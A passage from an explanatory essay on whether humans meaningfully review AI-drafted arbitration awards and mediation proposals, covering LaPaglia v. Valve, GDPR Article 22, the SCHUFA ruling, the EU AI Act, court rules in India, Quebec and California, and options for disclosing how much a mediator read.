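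His petition, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), listed statements in the award that nobody had put in evidence. One was that Roblox, which the petition called a children's game, had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that paragraph, and it answered that the awkward, repetitive wording suggested it had. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia also alleged that Saydah had said he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the award came 15 days after the final written arguments.

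This evidence is weak because human arbitrators also make unsupported statements and hurry before holidays, and a chatbot's opinion is not reliable evidence of who wrote a paragraph. Valve pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had invented.

In December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right. The petition raised no question of federal law, and LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award that June.

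The case therefore leaves open whether an American court would set aside an award because AI wrote it. Federal law allows courts to set aside awards only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself.

The Canadian reasoning also depends on what the parties agreed. Parties in the AAA's system consent in advance to an AI's preliminary decision, so they cannot easily complain that an AI made it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties who expressly agree to let AI decide some or all of the case would have very little room to challenge the award on this ground. They could presumably still complain if they had agreed to human review and nobody carried it out.

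### When does a human count under European data law?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

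An organisation can avoid Article 22 by involving a human in the original decision, but under guidelines from European data protection authorities, that involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but a reviewer who approves an AI's decision in twenty seconds without opening the file has not considered the data, even if they have the authority to change the decision.

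In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the lender could not have explained how the score was calculated.

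According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage separating strong from weak reliance, and a high rate of agreement could be misleading on its own. An arbitrator who approves 95 of 100 drafts may have studied every file and found the drafts good, or may have read none of the files. A court would need evidence of what the arbitrator read and whether they formed their own view.

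The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions of this kind and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. This gives organisations an incentive to add a human, because the duty does not apply if the decision is no longer solely automated. The guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling make it harder to avoid the duty by adding a nominal reviewer, though an outsider may struggle to find out how much the reviewer did.

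### Is a settlement proposal a decision?

Suppose the deposit dispute took place in Europe. A proposal of $1,150 does not change the tenant's rights. If she refuses it, she keeps her claim, and if she signs, the settlement binds her because she agreed to it. On this reading, the proposal is not a decision under Article 22, even if no human looked at it.

One counterargument is that a credit score does not change anybody's rights by itself either, yet the SCHUFA ruling treated it as a decision because the lender relied on it so strongly. But the lender was deciding what would happen to somebody else, while the tenant decides for herself. If she relies on the proposal just as heavily, for instance because she thinks a mediator has checked it, that could undermine her consent, as argued earlier, without making the proposal a decision about her.

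The counterargument is stronger when refusing is difficult. A service might treat three days of silence as acceptance or, as Sankary did in the lease dispute, ask both sides to promise in advance to accept a figure they haven't seen. The software's figure could then bind the tenant without her freely accepting it after she sees it.

A mediation service's software can also make decisions without first proposing them to the parties. It might reject the tenant's claim as unsuitable for mediation or close her case because she missed a deadline. Her right to refuse a settlement does not protect her from such decisions, so Article 22 is more likely to apply to them, provided they affect her significantly.

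The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether settlement proposals are decisions under Article 22. If they are not, the article sets no minimum for a mediator's review and does not require the service to explain how its software arrived at $1,150.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. The list also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which covers arbitration and mediation, but an explanatory passage in the Act limits this second category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

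An AI system that drafts binding awards clearly fits, but it is less certain whether one used in mediation does. A signed settlement has legal effects, but a program that only helps the landlord and the tenant talk does not apply the law to their case. A program that decides who should pay for the carpet comes closer to doing so. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and that exemption might cover a tool that turns the messages into a timeline.

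Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and ignore or reverse its output. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties make careful oversight possible but do not guarantee it. A service could give its mediators good training, a clear screen and a button for rejecting drafts, then assign them so many cases that they have six minutes for each. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object, but the Act sets no minimum reading time or number of documents to be read.

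The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems.

Since August 2026, people who interact directly with an AI system must also be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. A European service could therefore no longer let disputants mistake a program for a person, as most of the Haifa students did. But it could still display "You are chatting with an AI program. A mediator reviews every proposal" when the mediator only glances at each one.

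The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A full answer might reveal that the human did very little. But this right also requires a decision, so it may not help someone who has received only a proposal.

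### Rules for judges and arbitrators

On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations on AI in courts. They would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. A month later, the court criticised two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI as if it were precedent.

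The Indian draft clearly requires more than a human signature, but the word "subservient" does not specify how much of the file a judge must read. The draft also requires full disclosure when somebody submits AI-generated output to a court as independent evidence. That disclosure is made to the court and concerns the evidence, so a litigant would not learn from it how much of the judgment AI wrote.

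Quebec's courts adopted a more specific rule in September 2026, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. Saint-Arnaud (2026), in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, reports that AI may support judges but not replace their reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation. Judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft their reasons, according to Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. The rule therefore requires a minimum of work from judges, who must write the first draft themselves and might change their minds while writing it.

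California's SB 574, which became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026), covers arbitrators as well. The bill, as ComplexDiscovery quoted it in August, bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, where practical, let them comment.

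That disclosure duty covers only some of what the parties might want to know. Suppose the tenant and the landlord went to arbitration, and the arbitrator learned from the AI that rental carpets usually last seven years. The arbitrator would have to disclose this if neither side had mentioned it. If the AI instead assessed the photographs they had submitted and suggested $1,150, the duty would not cover that suggestion because it added nothing from outside the record, even though it influenced the result much more. The ban on delegation might then apply, but the tenant would have difficulty finding out that the arbitrator had broken it.

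It is also unclear how the ban affects systems in which an AI drafts the award. Reed Smith (2026) thought that an early version would have kept the AAA's AI arbitrator out of cases based in California, and noted that the bill set no penalties for arbitrators. The words "any part" could also exclude the AI arbitrator if they cover an AI's preliminary decision, though the AAA could reply that only the human decides. Horton adds that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

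Professional bodies rely mostly on guidance. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) advises arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers. Its guideline, quoted by Arbitration Matters, also advises against delegating legal analysis or the interpretation of facts if this could influence a decision. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources, and tell the parties which tools they use.

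Practitioners disagree about whether disclosure should be compulsory. At a panel described in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee), Michele Sonen of the legal technology company Jus Mundi favoured disclosure but was wary of making it mandatory, and preferred that parties discuss it with the tribunal. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without informing the parties. Oliver Armas, an arbitration lawyer, thought tribunals could use AI for everything except the decision itself.

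Armas's line may be hard to draw in practice, because a summary that leaves out the move-in checklist can determine the result before the arbitrator decides anything. In a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, cited by the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 66% of respondents supported using AI to summarise submissions, and 77% were comfortable with its help in calculating damages, costs and interest. An arbitrator can check a calculation by repeating it, but has to read the submissions to notice what a summary has omitted.

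### Older duties that fit mediation better

Codes of conduct for mediators are a better starting point than bans on delegating decisions, which do little in mediation because the mediator has no decision to delegate. The Model Standards used in the United States aim to let parties make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. The European Code of Conduct for Mediators requires a mediator to ensure that the parties understand the mediator's role.

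Both codes predate today's AI systems, but their principles apply easily to these systems. If the tenant thinks her mediator studied the photographs when the mediator only glanced at the draft, she misunderstands the mediator's role. On this reading, the mediator should correct her, even if "reviewed by a mediator" is literally true. But the codes are usually voluntary, and a mediator may never learn what she believes.

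The main rules place different demands on the human and on what the parties learn.

| Rule | What the human must do | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec arbitration judgment | Reason for themselves and check authorities | No general disclosure duty |
| GDPR Article 22 and its guidelines | Review meaningfully, if the decision is to count as more than automated | That a decision is solely automated, and its logic |
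| AI Act | Be competent and able to override a high-risk system | That they are dealing with AI and, for some decisions, its role |
| Indian draft | Keep control of the decision and answer for it | When somebody offers AI output as independent evidence |
| California law | Delegate no part of an arbitral decision | When an arbitrator relies on AI material from outside the record |
| Ciarb guideline | Exercise independent judgment | Arbitrators should consult them about using AI |
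| AAA guidance | Exercise independent judgment and verify output | Which AI tools the arbitrator uses |
| Mediators' codes | Support free and informed choices | What the mediator's role is |

### What should the label tell the tenant?

None of these rules clearly requires a service to tell the tenant that her mediator spent twenty seconds on the proposal. A service could choose among several disclosures, and her beliefs would depend on which one it chose.

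| Disclosure | What she learns | What she may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-assisted" | Software had some part in the proposal | She may think the mediator chose the figure and AI tidied the wording |
| "Reviewed by a mediator" | A person saw the proposal | She may think the mediator read her messages and opened the photographs |
| What the mediator read, changed and could have changed | How much the mediator did in her case | She may overestimate how many mistakes such a review would catch |

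Labeling a text "AI-drafted" corrects a party's belief that no machine was involved. If the label is "AI-drafted and reviewed by a mediator", she knows who wrote the first version but still can't tell whether anybody checked it.

The third disclosure could read: "An AI program chose this figure. Your mediator read its half-page summary but did not open your messages, photographs or checklist. The mediator changed nothing, but could have changed any term."

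Each part of this statement corrects a different mistake. A party who knows what the mediator read can judge how much attention her case received. She also needs to know what the mediator changed, to see whether the review altered this proposal, and what the mediator could have changed, to decide whether it is worth asking for a correction. All three are needed because a mediator may have read everything without the power to change the proposal, or may have had full authority and read nothing.

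If the tenant learns from the statement that nobody opened the checklist, she can ask the mediator to open it before she signs. In the deposit example, that request could be worth $350 to her. She would also need an error rate to tell whether "changed nothing" is good news.

No published study appears to have tested any of these three disclosures on people settling a real dispute. A useful test would assign the disclosures at random, count how many tenants ask for a closer look, and check whether the terms improve when they do.

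Such a test should also measure the mediators' behaviour. A mediator who has to write "did not open the checklist" may decide to open it, so the disclosure could also improve the review. A busy service might let its software fill in the statement, for example by marking every document that appeared on the mediator's screen as "read". The software would have to record how long the mediator had each document open, and even that would not prove that anybody had read it.

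Services may be reluctant to make the detailed statement voluntarily. Research described earlier found that people trust someone less after that person admits using AI, so a service that makes the statement could lose customers to one that prints only "reviewed by a mediator". A rule requiring the statement from every service would remove that disadvantage.
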